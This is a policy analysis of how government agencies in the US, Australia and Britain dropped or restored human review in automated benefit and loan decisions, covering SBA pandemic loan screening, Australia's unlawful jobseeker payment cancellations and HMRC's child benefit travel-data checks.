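The agency also ran the automated screening on the 5.1 million first-round loans, which flagged about 2 million of them (39%) for further review. A mismatch in a business's name was enough to trigger a flag, so a flag alone was not evidence of fraud, and people had to check which ones mattered. At half an hour per file, that would take a million hours, enough to occupy about 560 reviewers for a year. The agency's own anti-fraud teams eventually grew from 2 full-time employees to 280, and contractors handled PPP loan reviews.

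### Clearing flags without reading files

In November 2020, the contractor that reviewed PPP loans began using a machine-learning model, trained on earlier reviews, to predict which loans the SBA would approve for forgiveness. The contractor then recommended that the SBA forgive about 92,000 flagged loans without manual review. SBA officials told GAO that the tool's main purpose was to reduce the number of files people had to read.

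Sorting cases by risk is a reasonable response to a backlog, and the 92,000 loans were equal to less than 5% of the 2 million flagged. But they had failed checks that, a few months later, would have stopped a new loan from going out, and GAO questioned how useful those checks were if the model could override their results. The model also couldn't be much better than the reviews it was trained on. The agency has since stopped using it. The agency had promoted the tool as the "first of its kind artificial intelligence", but told GAO that it had never had any uses of AI to report.

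Some of the human reviews were poor. GAO cites a sample of 176 PPP loans with Do Not Pay matches, of which the inspector general thought the agency had properly resolved only 84. For the other 92, staff either relied on general memos that did not address the match or kept too little documentation to support the decision. The inspector general estimated from the sample that the agency had forgiven more than 12,000 loans, worth over $1.4 billion, without verifying that the borrowers were eligible.

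The same problem appeared in a check on large businesses. SBA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes 48 loans, worth about $343 million, to businesses that may have had too many employees to qualify. SBA had forgiven 29 of them based on memos unrelated to business size, and it lacked enough documentation for the other 19. In its full review of these loans, SBA OIG (2025) attributed the failure to procedural changes that let SBA forgive flagged loans before anyone reviewed them manually.

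A lender could also clear a hold code by certifying that it had collected the right documents. In March 2021 an applicant with a felony conviction sought about $73,000 for a business with invented employees. The screening missed the conviction but flagged the date the business was formed. The lender certified that the borrower was eligible, the loan went through, and the borrower spent some of it on a luxury car. These reviewers worked for lenders that the agency had guaranteed against loss. The agency also kept no record of which applications lenders had refused, so an applicant turned down by one bank could try a less careful one.

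In June 2021 the agency began reviewing the loans at highest risk of fraud first, instead of starting with borrowers who had applied for forgiveness. This let staff look at suspicious borrowers who might never apply. But staff did not review some other loans until after the agency had forgiven them.

### Reviews that could end only in approval

Since July 2021 the agency has used hold code 70 to mark forgiven loans that it now suspects it should not have forgiven. In May 2024 there were 37,938 such loans, worth about $4.6 billion. Newsday calculated that they made up about 0.3% of all PPP loans.

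According to SBA OIG, a review of one of these loans can take four steps. A loan specialist examines the file and recommends clearing the code or denying the loan or its forgiveness, in whole or in part. Another specialist then approves or rejects the recommendation. If both want to clear the code, the case is closed. Otherwise it goes to a higher panel, which can decide it or refer it to the office that runs the loan programmes.

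The agency had completed only the first two steps because its review software did not support the other two. Specialists could close a case if they thought the loan was fine, but if they found a problem, they could only send it to a stage that did not yet work. The agency could not tell the inspector general when it would fix the software, and it had not decided how to recover the money. In its reply, the agency pointed out that it had closed 4,417 reviews of loans of $25,000 or less, all of which ended in full approval.

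This review had almost no effect on borrowers who should have had to repay. Staff had the file and evidently the time to read it, but the agency had no way to act on an unfavourable finding. Hiring more specialists would only have lengthened the queue of cases waiting for the agency to act.

About 26,200 of the 37,938 loans were for $25,000 or less. These made up 69% of the loans but only 10% of the money, and officials told the inspector general that they might not try to recover them. The officials relied on a May 2021 memo that allowed reviewers to ignore discrepancies of up to 5% of the loan or $25,000, whichever was less. On a $20,000 loan, that would excuse a discrepancy of up to $1,000. The inspector general objected that these borrowers might not have been entitled to the loans at all.

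The cost of pursuing small loans might still justify leaving them alone, but the agency had not supplied a cost analysis. Management replied that it had never treated the flagged loans as too small to matter, that it was still reviewing loans of all sizes, and that it would complete the last steps once it had settled its recovery policy. According to Newsday, it also argued that not every case needs all four steps. Management agreed to finish the reviews and write the missing policy.

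### Fraud referrals without enough information

Reviews can also lose their effect when reviewers refer cases to investigators. The agency sent its inspector general almost 3 million referrals for suspected EIDL fraud, 2.46 million about applications it had blocked and 520,000 about loans and grants it had paid. The inspector general's staff told GAO that they could not use about 2 million of these because they were duplicates, contained errors, or had too little information to start an investigation. The agency had sent the referrals in different formats over the years, including spreadsheets and emails.

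Since only 520,000 referrals concerned money already paid out, about 1.5 million of the unusable ones must have been about blocked applications. In those cases the agency had already prevented the loss but gave up the chance to prosecute. GAO does not give the number of unusable referrals among the paid loans, where the information mattered more. GAO recommended that the agency and its inspector general agree on what a referral should contain, and the agency accepted this in March 2025, nearly three years after EIDL funding ended.

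The SBA also took a long time to carry out the inspector general's recommendations. At the end of 2024, it had still not completed 15 of the 39 pandemic recommendations that were open in June 2023, according to SBA OIG's *COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape Recommendations Update* (2025). Some of the 15 were about computer security or contracts, and one was to review 179 PPP loans, worth about $684 million, whose recipients may have been too large to qualify.

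### Two estimates of the fraud

In June 2023 the inspector general estimated that the agency had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans, about 17% of the money in the two programmes. The agency disputed this and, that same month, published its own estimate of about $36 billion.

The estimates differ mainly in how strong the suspicion had to be for a loan to be counted. The SBA's inspector general used past investigations and data analysis to identify fraudsters' methods, then counted the loans that matched, which it describes as warranting investigation. The SBA started with everything its software had flagged, removed the cases its reviews had cleared, and counted those it considered likely fraud. The table also gives the amount in loans that the SBA had marked with fraud hold codes.

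| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's initial flags | over $400 billion | Applications, loans and grants with any sign that called for further review |
| Inspector general's estimate | over $200 billion | Loans that match known fraud methods |
| Fraud hold codes | $51 billion | Loans the agency had marked as suspected or confirmed fraud |
| Agency's estimate | about $36 billion | Cases it judged likely fraud after review, plus a projection for unfinished reviews |

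The agency's $36 billion figure is too low if staff cleared other flags as loosely as they cleared the sampled Do Not Pay matches. The inspector general's figure probably includes some honest borrowers, such as those who shared an accountant.

The agency supported its estimate with repayment data. It expected 85.6% of EIDL borrowers to make at least one payment and another 8.1% to pay nothing for ordinary reasons, such as a failed business. That left 6.3%, or about $24 billion, as possible fraud. But this method counts only borrowers who never paid, and someone who exaggerated their revenue to get a larger loan might well make a few payments. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, and only a court can establish that a particular loan was fraudulent.

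### Programmes that started after the losses

The agency's strongest evidence that it had learned from 2020 comes from two grant programmes it opened in 2021, one for restaurants and one for live entertainment venues. In both, the agency checked tax records before paying, and staff reviewed flagged applications. The agency estimated that likely fraud made up 0.75% of the $28.6 billion for restaurants and 0.33% of the $14.6 billion for venues.

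These are good results, but the comparison with 2020 is weaker than it looks. By the same standard, the agency expected to refer $7.4 billion of PPP's $792 billion to investigators, also below 1%. Only EIDL was clearly worse, with about $28 billion of likely fraud in $405 billion, or 7%. The 2021 programmes were also far smaller. Fewer than 600 venue applications had fraud alerts, so a small team could read them all carefully.

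The agency also added fraud checks to its regular loans for hurricanes, floods and similar disasters. From October 2022, loan officers received a daily list of applicants whose taxpayer number matched an EIDL borrower with a fraud hold code. A new system, phased in between August 2023 and January 2024, also searched for PPP loans and sent flagged applications to a risk reviewer and then a team leader, which in effect restored the Rule of Two for those applications.

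SBA OIG's *Approved Disaster Assistance Loans Matching COVID-19 EIDLs and PPP Loans* (2024) found that these controls had led the agency to decline 5,625 applications, but that the agency had approved 188 others, worth about $8.1 million, despite a matching fraud code. Of these 188, 174 had gone through the older system, where they made up about 5% of the matches between March 2020 and December 2023. That period includes more than two years before the daily lists began, so the 5% does not measure how well the lists worked.

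Under the new system, the agency wrongly approved 14 of 3,214 matching applications, less than 1%. Thirteen got through because a miscommunication had left two of the fraud codes out of the search, so the software never flagged the matches and reviewers could not catch them. In the last case, a reviewer saw the match but decided that the code did not indicate fraud, although the earlier loan was part of a scheme whose organizer had pleaded guilty. The agency blamed a gap in training and stopped the loan before paying it.

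The inspector general treated only approvals as possible mistakes. Reviewers had properly cleared 11 of the 3,214 applications and declined 2,251, and most of the rest were still in progress or cancelled. A fraud code may reflect only a suspicion, so some of the people declined may have been honest applicants who had just been through a disaster. Reviewing a sample of those refusals would show how often this happened.

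### The screening of ordinary business loans

The agency did not apply this lesson to its main lending programme, 7(a), in which it guarantees part of ordinary bank loans to small businesses. It took over eligibility screening from lenders but left out several basic checks, such as whether the business was in a foreign country. Coleman (2026), in *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*, a trade newsletter, quotes the inspector general's finding that about $32 billion in loans had been made with limited assurance that the borrowers were eligible. The agency handed the screening back to lenders in June 2025.

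As in PPP, a reviewer could clear errors the system raised. Coleman (2026), in *SBA to Review Loans Approved from August 2023 through December 2024*, reports that the agency had not documented 38% of these clearances. To remedy this, the agency flagged 73,302 loans for review if a lender asks it to pay on the guarantee, so loans that fail will be checked before it pays. Loans to ineligible borrowers who repay will never be checked, though they cost the government little.

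This was a separate reversal, and an unusual one, because the agency widened review by returning it to outside lenders. These lenders have more to lose on 7(a) loans than they did on PPP loans, since the agency does not guarantee the full amount. The agency had started the central screening in 2023, when it was defending its record on pandemic fraud.

### Suspensions and collections in 2026

Both pandemic programmes closed years ago, so no one can test whether manual review of new applications would have lasted. The agency has continued to pursue the old loans. By spring 2025, SBA OIG (2025) had counted nearly $30 billion returned through seizures, banks and borrowers, and 1,045 convictions since March 2020.

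Enforcement became much broader under the Trump administration. In February 2026, SBA (2026) announced that it had suspended 111,620 California borrowers over suspected fraud. They had received more than $8.6 billion. It then moved through other states one at a time, adding 7,800 Wisconsin borrowers in July (SBA, 2026). By September the national total was nearly 870,000 people, linked to an estimated $39 billion, according to IANS's *US suspends 870,000 borrowers over suspected fraud* (2026). CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs* (2026) reported that the suspended borrowers could not receive future federal loans.

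In April, the SBA also sent 562,000 overdue loans, worth $22.2 billion, to the Treasury for collection (SBA, 2026). The agency had flagged all of them for suspected fraud under the previous administration, which the SBA accused of running a "de facto amnesty". The SBA said the inspector general had investigated fewer than 1,000 of the borrowers. The announcement is openly partisan, but that figure fits the earlier evidence that the agency flagged far more loans than anyone followed up on.

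Collecting an overdue loan does not in itself accuse the borrower of fraud, because the borrower owes the money either way. The exception is someone whose identity was stolen to get the loan. Identity theft was common in EIDL, and one fraudulent application used the name of an SBA district director. A suspension is closer to an accusation, because it rests on suspicion and can deprive someone of help after a later disaster.

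The agency attributes the April referral to an "extensive review" but does not describe it. It is unclear how many of the 870,000 suspended borrowers' files an employee has read. At half an hour per file, about 240 people could read them all in a year, so individual review would have been feasible. If the agency relied mainly on its old flags, it penalized borrowers without a close look, using data that had earlier let too many people through, and some of those borrowers will have done nothing wrong.

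Russell (2026), in *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities*, reported in September that the SBA had referred more than $200 billion in suspected fraud to the Internal Revenue Service, which was investigating tax liabilities on potentially $100 billion of it. The referral is about five times the $39 billion linked to the suspended borrowers, so the government is still using very different measures of the same fraud. In 2026, as Coleman noted, the inspector general reported that auditors could not give an opinion on the SBA's accounts for the sixth year in a row because they could not obtain enough evidence.

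## Australia's 2022 rule on human decisions and the payments cancelled without them

In April 2022 Australia's parliament changed one word in the law on jobseekers' payments. Officials had been required to cancel the payment of anyone who persistently missed obligations, such as appointments or job applications, without a reasonable excuse, and the change let them decide not to. Nobody changed the computer system that carried out the cancellations, and by July 2024 it had unlawfully cut off 964 people. Services Australia, which had run Robodebt, was also responsible for these cancellations, so the case is a fair test of whether the agency had applied the lesson of Robodebt to its other programmes.

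### Demerits and penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, sets the penalties for people on unemployment and some other benefits who miss their "mutual obligations". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and Services Australia applies the heaviest penalties. Employment services providers, which are private companies under government contract, set most people's obligations and record when they miss them.

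The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, describes the framework's stages in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Someone who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the requirements suit them. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment, and anyone it considers capable of complying enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third leads to cancellation. The person then gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. On the lowest rate of JobSeeker Payment in 2025, those four weeks meant losing about $1,430.

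Suspensions are far more common than cancellations. A suspended payment stops until the person complies, and the agency then pays the arrears. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites a review in which the consulting firm Deloitte counted about 641,000 people with obligations in one quarter. Some 195,000 of them had a payment suspended. By comparison, there were 964 cancellations in 27 months, or about 36 a month.

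### A second question for the officer

Before 2022, a Services Australia officer dealing with a third failure in the Penalty Zone had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the law required the payment to be cancelled. On April 8, 2022, "must" was changed to "may" in the law, so the officer also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

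This widened human review by giving the officer the power to spare someone who had no excuse. Whether it was a reversal is less clear. Shepparton News, a regional newspaper, describes the requirement as one of the laws introduced after Robodebt. The timing is right, but DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had only wanted the law to better reflect existing practice.

In practice, an officer who rejected an excuse recorded the failure in the computer system, which cancelled the payment immediately. The system had no step for deciding against cancellation, and officers did not consider the question on their own. They therefore decided whether to accept the excuse, but not whether to cancel the payment.

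Labour costs, which helped keep income averaging in use under Robodebt, do not explain this omission. At half an hour each, 36 extra decisions a month would have taken 18 hours, about an eighth of one officer's time, and the officer already had the file open.

The 964 people had their payments cancelled without the judgement the law required. Some of them would have lost their payments even if an officer had considered their circumstances. According to a legal service quoted in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), 46% of the people affected were Indigenous Australians.

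### What each team thought the other knew

DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that they had never designed that wording to support automated decisions. Nobody asked whether a system built around "must" could comply with a law that used "may".

Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". The two agencies met within days. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on Services Australia's work. Services Australia raised no further concerns,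 and the government introduced the bill a month later. The Ombudsman acknowledged that the change was a small part of a large bill prepared quickly.

The routine checks that followed had little chance of finding the error. DEWR tested new software against its business rules, but nobody had rewritten those rules to match the new law, so software that followed the old rules would pass. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but they also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The agency's team for investigating serious harm to customers looked for signs of poor administration, and these cancellations appeared normal.

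DEWR had other reasons to distrust the system. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and a second error was found in June 2021. Together the two errors affected 1,165 people, and DEWR did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

### Ten months from warning to pause

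Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the missing discretion in September 2023, two months after the Robodebt Royal Commission published its report. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the issue. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on July 4.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments as soon as it learned of the risk, but thought it certainly should have once it had the draft advice. By continuing, he wrote, it passed the risk to jobseekers instead of bearing it. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 of the 964 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft. A pause would have cost the government a few weeks of benefit for each person.

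DEWR did not announce the pause in July. It briefed the Ombudsman's staff in late November and mentioned possible errors the next day in a release of quarterly data. The system had cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different rule after DEWR decided to stop.

DEWR accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations and conceded in its reply that neither the original framework nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and software. It also conceded that its legal, policy and operational checks were too fragmented for such a complex system. Deloitte's review, finished in June 2025, had gone further, finding that the system's logic did not match the law or the policy. The reviewers could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

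### The penalties that returned in October 2026

DEWR gradually extended the pause to other penalties. The table gives the dates from DEWR's page about the pauses and the position in late 2026, according to DEWR and a statement by its secretary, Simon Duggan.

| Decision | Paused | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | July 4, 2024 | Paused until early 2027 |
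| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | September 24, 2024 | Resumed October 26, 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own conduct | March 5, 2025 | Paused until early 2027 |
| Reduction for persistent failures | March 6, 2025 | Paused until early 2027 |
| Suspension for refusing work | July 5, 2025 | Resumed October 26, 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing work | July 5, 2025 | Paused until early 2027 |

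The government funded human decision-makers in December 2025. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that the process would take full account of a jobseeker's circumstances, such as domestic violence or a risk of homelessness, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for missed obligations. In mid-2026 Duggan told a Senate committee that this required substantial changes to software and procedures, and training for the decision-makers. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan then gave the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date. If DEWR keeps to that timetable, officers will be able to use the discretion almost five years after parliament created it in April 2022.

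It is uncertain how much human judgement goes into the cancellations that resumed in October. They apply to people who missed an obligation and then failed to get back in touch, or to give a valid reason, within four weeks of being told to. In the August statement, Duggan promised "enhanced human decision making" for the penalties that stayed paused. For the returning ones, he mentioned software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards, but did not promise that an officer would consider each case first. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that payments can again be cancelled "without human oversight".

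The Antipoverty Centre and four other organizations on DEWR's reference group say that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in one year before the pause. Persistent failures led to about 430 cancellations a year. If the Antipoverty Centre is right, DEWR has restarted the larger group of cancellations without human decisions, while the smaller group remains paused until people make those decisions.

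Reviewing 80,000 cases a year at half an hour each would take about 22 full-time officers, which a national benefits agency could afford. Reaching people who have been out of contact for a month would be harder. Many of them have probably found work and lost nothing, and DEWR plans to take this into account when it assesses compensation. The officers would have to find the others, who may be ill or homeless and unable to respond.

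In these cancellations, the system also started the four-week period for reconnecting when people were notified of the missed obligation, instead of when they were notified that they had to reconnect, so they had two days less. Carney cites an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, that this put about 310,000 people at risk of cancellation. The group's chief executive says their payments were cancelled illegally. Even if that is right, the two days changed the outcome only for people who would have reconnected in that time.

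DEWR argues that restarting lawful penalties is part of its duty to administer the law parliament passed. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports the advocates' answer that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions. The five organizations want the framework abolished, and say that callers to DEWR's national customer service line routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. Such waits would leave someone whose payment was cancelled by mistake little chance of a quick correction.

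DEWR has also begun inviting people to claim compensation, in batches from October 2026. Many recipients previously had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back, according to Shepparton News.

### What the officer will know

Even with a proper decision step, an officer will depend on the provider's records. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined providers' decisions and was released in December 2025. According to Carney, the Ombudsman found that providers' records were often "minimal and generic" and that newly disclosed information was the reason for 61% of overturned decisions on missed obligations.

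An officer reading such a file cannot tell that the person was escaping a violent partner or sleeping in a car. The new decision-makers will need time to speak to people before they decide, or they will have discretion in name only. Carney says Services Australia has some appreciation of the work required, but DEWR refused to concede that serious reform was needed. In his view, both agencies and the Ombudsman lack a deep understanding of the problem of leaving such decisions to the staff of profit-making providers.

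Providers' decisions also contribute to payment suspensions, which are much more common than cancellations. The five organizations point out that providers and automated systems could still suspend payments throughout the pause in cancellations. By Deloitte's count, suspensions affected about 65,000 people a month, so most of the framework's pressure on jobseekers continued.

### The framework the 2022 law required

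Parliament added another safeguard to the 2022 law after concerns about automated employment services. It required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023 but put it aside because, after the Robodebt Royal Commission, it wanted to wait for the Attorney-General's Department to work out government-wide rules for automated decisions.

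The wish for consistency was reasonable, but it let a general reform prompted by Robodebt delay a specific protection that was already compulsory. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR said many of the protections already existed in practice. It did not consult the public on a draft until September 2026, and was still considering the responses when it restarted the two penalties in October.

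### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The reform DEWR was waiting for came from the Royal Commission's recommendation 17.1, which asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language where they used automation, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness and fairness.

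The government accepted both recommendations in 2023, but this committed it to little because it had only been asked to consider them. In November 2024, a Senate committee on artificial intelligence also backed both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper the same month and took submissions until January 2025.

Carney found in early 2026 that the government had still not proposed a legal framework. The consultation paper had left out the audit body. He thought that body's work might at best fall to an AI Safety Institute that the government promised in its National AI Plan of December 2025. In the same plan, the government dropped its earlier idea of separate AI legislation, which made Carney doubt that the consultation would lead to anything. A private member's bill on automated decisions reached parliament in 2026, but such bills seldom pass without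 government support.

The government has done more on transparency and internal policy. Services Australia published a statement on its use of automation and AI in February 2025, and a strategy in May. The agency promises to pause any system that stops meeting its requirements and to have a person check results "where appropriate". Since December 2025, a revised policy on AI in government has required agencies to name who is accountable for each use and to assess the risks. Carney accepts that much of the policy is mandatory but calls its monitoring and enforcement "murky". The policy also may not cover systems that follow fixed rules and need no AI, such as the one that cancelled the 964 payments.

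### Individual appeals and a shared error

Carney, an emeritus professor of law who ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, argues that Australia has rebuilt the protections for individuals but left the causes of mass errors in place. The completed reforms fit that description. The new Administrative Review Tribunal must publish some first-level rulings of the kind that the department could keep from the public under Robodebt. Its leaders can refer a recurring problem to ministers and department heads, and an appeals panel can give more authoritative rulings. Under a 2025 law, public servants must actively help the Ombudsman, who also has stronger powers to obtain records.

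The table sets these reforms beside the unfinished ones and estimates what each could have done about the 964 cancellations.

| Reform | Position | Likely effect on the 964 cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Published rulings and a new appeals panel | In force | Little, unless someone appealed on this point |
| Stronger powers for the Ombudsman | In force | Faster investigation once someone raised the problem |
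| Services Australia's statement on automation | Published | Little, because the agency thought the system was lawful |
| Digital Protections Framework | Draft in late 2026 | Some, if quality checks had covered the law as well as the software |
| Legal framework (17.1) | No government proposal by early 2026 | Outsiders could have compared the business rules with the law |
| Audit body (17.2) | Not established by early 2026 | The best chance of early detection |

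The cancellations support Carney's point about appeals. Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. At that rate, 964 cancellations would have produced fewer than one appeal. People who lose their whole income may appeal more often than people with a debt, but they would have needed to know that the officer had a choice. Someone who had missed an appointment without an excuse would have had little reason to think the cancellation was unlawful.

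The case gives less support to Carney's explanation of the deeper causes. He argues that a system that leaves so many decisions to for-profit providers cannot be properly accountable. That may be true of demerits and suspensions, but the error behind the 964 cancellations arose between two government agencies and within one of them, so the software would still have cancelled the payments if public servants had done all the providers' work.

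Carney also thinks the government cannot switch the framework off, because it has contracts with providers and would suffer politically, so it has to repair the system while running it. He disagrees with the groups that want abolition. The pause is some evidence for abolition, since DEWR stopped every reduction and cancellation for more than a year and the employment service kept operating. But suspensions continued, so nobody has tested how the service would run without penalties.

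In 2025 the government dealt with a mass error all at once by passing a law on income apportionment, a separate unlawful method of dividing pay between benefit fortnights. The law retrospectively validated the old practice and offered people up to $600 each, at a total cost of $286 million. This spared Services Australia from recalculating old payments without the daily earnings records it would have needed, but it didn't help the agency notice similar errors sooner.

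The recommended audit body looks more useful than the recommended legal framework. Jobseekers were already covered by one provision that called for human judgement and another that required digital protections, but DEWR failed to carry out either for years. A new statute could also go unimplemented if nobody outside the department checks the software against it. The check would have been simple in this case because the system treated every rejected excuse the same way. An auditor with a copy of the new law and a handful of files could have found the missing decision in the first month.

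## Britain and private firms, 2024 to 2026: checks dropped and put back

In October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, realised that it had stopped child benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it. HMRC had dropped a check by experienced staff earlier that year, and it restored a simpler version within weeks. It reacted faster than Australia's employment department, which took ten months after the first warning to pause its unlawful cancellations.

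### A match with flight records

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents do not normally have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so someone who moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving it for years. In 2024 HMRC piloted a way to find these people. It sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which sent back the details of those who appeared from airline data to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

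The travel data could only be a starting point, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the data include people who booked a flight and never took it. In the data, a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed not to have returned.

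In the pilot, experienced compliance staff therefore looked up each match in PAYE, the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. Wages from a British job during or after the apparent absence suggested that the person still lived in the country. The staff had to use judgement, because a company pension or an international employer could produce similar records. They removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments immediately and eventually found 61% of them ineligible.

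HMRC took this high rate as support for suspending payments before asking questions. But the other 39%, about 1,400 eligible claimants, temporarily lost their payments even with the check in place.

### The workshop of May 2025

HMRC had planned to use tax credits staff for the full rollout because they knew compliance work and that benefit was closing, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff decided to move the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, after the payments had stopped. HMRC told the auditors that the check was too complicated for inexperienced staff to do at the start.

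The same workshop approved a longer form, with 14 pages and 73 questions, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC did not test it. The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel instead of the pilot's 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some enquiries concerned absences from before the child was born.

No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. A cross-government board recommended the wider rollout after the workshop, relying on the pilot's results. The pilot's success rate came from a process that HMRC had already decided not to use, but HMRC did not tell the board about the changes because it considered them internal.

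HMRC told the auditors that employees made each suspension by hand, so the decisions were not automated. But without the PAYE check, those employees had little evidence beyond the travel match, so they could review very little until the claimant replied.

### Who lost their payments

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. One was a mother who, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, was in hospital with sepsis when the data showed her taking a flight. Others in Northern Ireland had returned through Dublin and crossed the land border, where nobody recorded their arrival.

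John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave parliament's Treasury Committee the latest results in a September letter (Marks, 2026). By July 27, 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible, or 61% of the closed cases, and found about 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants, or 90%, were eligible.

The National Audit Office's press notice, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants. This figure appears to leave out the people whose payments HMRC restored after checking PAYE. The auditors' full results, as of April 2026, show both groups.

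| Outcome | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

By this count, dropping the check explains about 38% of the wrongful suspensions. Most of the other 8,829 claimants would probably have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC suspended payments before asking claimants about their eligibility. The split is approximate because the later PAYE check was less rigorous than the original and tended to favour claimants, and because some people with jobs had already proved their eligibility before HMRC ran it.

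The number of ineligible claimants is uncertain too. HMRC had found about 1,000 by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February. In the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), the transcript of a January hearing, Marks said that the people whose cases remained open had not answered letters or calls, so HMRC treated them as having left the country. Many no doubt had, but failing to reply is weak evidence of leaving, as Michigan's default findings showed, and the total has since fallen by about 300 as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC probably also accepted some ineligible claimants, because it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

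### The check restored

HMRC had opened only about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September, when it began to scale up. A review of those cases would probably have exposed the problem. Instead, HMRC noticed the problem around mid-October, as more claimants called and the press and MPs began to complain. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week and over a fifth of the total.

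HMRC stopped opening them at the end of the month. By then it had trained the new staff to do a simplified PAYE check, and by mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments as a result. It took HMRC a few weeks to overcome the obstacle that had led the workshop to move the check, at least for this simpler version. HMRC backdated the payments of eligible claimants and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each on average.

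HMRC started again in March 2026 and restored the PAYE check at the start of the process. It also added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, excluded Northern Ireland residents who had left through the Republic, and asked for two documents as proof of residence instead of four. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their benefit, and another month before it decides whether to end it.

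The month's notice probably protects more people than the PAYE check does. HMRC found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July, so it is still questioning about as many eligible claimants as ineligible ones. But an eligible parent who replies in time now keeps the money.

At first HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week and had a separate team check the handling of every case. It raised the number to 100 a week in late April and must have gone well beyond that by summer, because it had opened almost 4,100 by July 27. In September, Marks told the committee that the scheme had moved into normal operation with the safeguards still in place.

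HMRC is still under pressure to find more cases because Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government budgeted for. HMRC is working with the Home Office to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel. A longer search was also one of the changes that went wrong in 2025, but this time HMRC plans to exclude absences from before the benefit award.

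### Carer's Allowance: correct alerts and growing debts

Carer's Allowance pays £86.45 a week to people who spend much of their time looking after someone with a disability. A carer who earns more than a set limit in a week loses the whole payment for that week. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives earnings data that its staff can use to spot likely breaches, but for years it let a backlog of alerts build up, so carers went on receiving money they would later have to repay.

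In Michigan and under Robodebt, automated systems produced accusations against people who had done nothing wrong, and an employee should have stopped them. Here the alerts were often right, and the harm came from how long carers waited to hear about them. At the current rate, a carer who is over the limit every week owes about £346 if DWP acts after four weeks and almost £13,500 if it acts after three years.

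More automation might have helped here. An automatic letter telling the carer that their earnings seemed too high would have let them cut their hours or end the claim, without accusing them of anything. DWP set cases aside for review but did not review enough of them, much as the US Small Business Administration left flagged loans waiting for a review stage that did not work.

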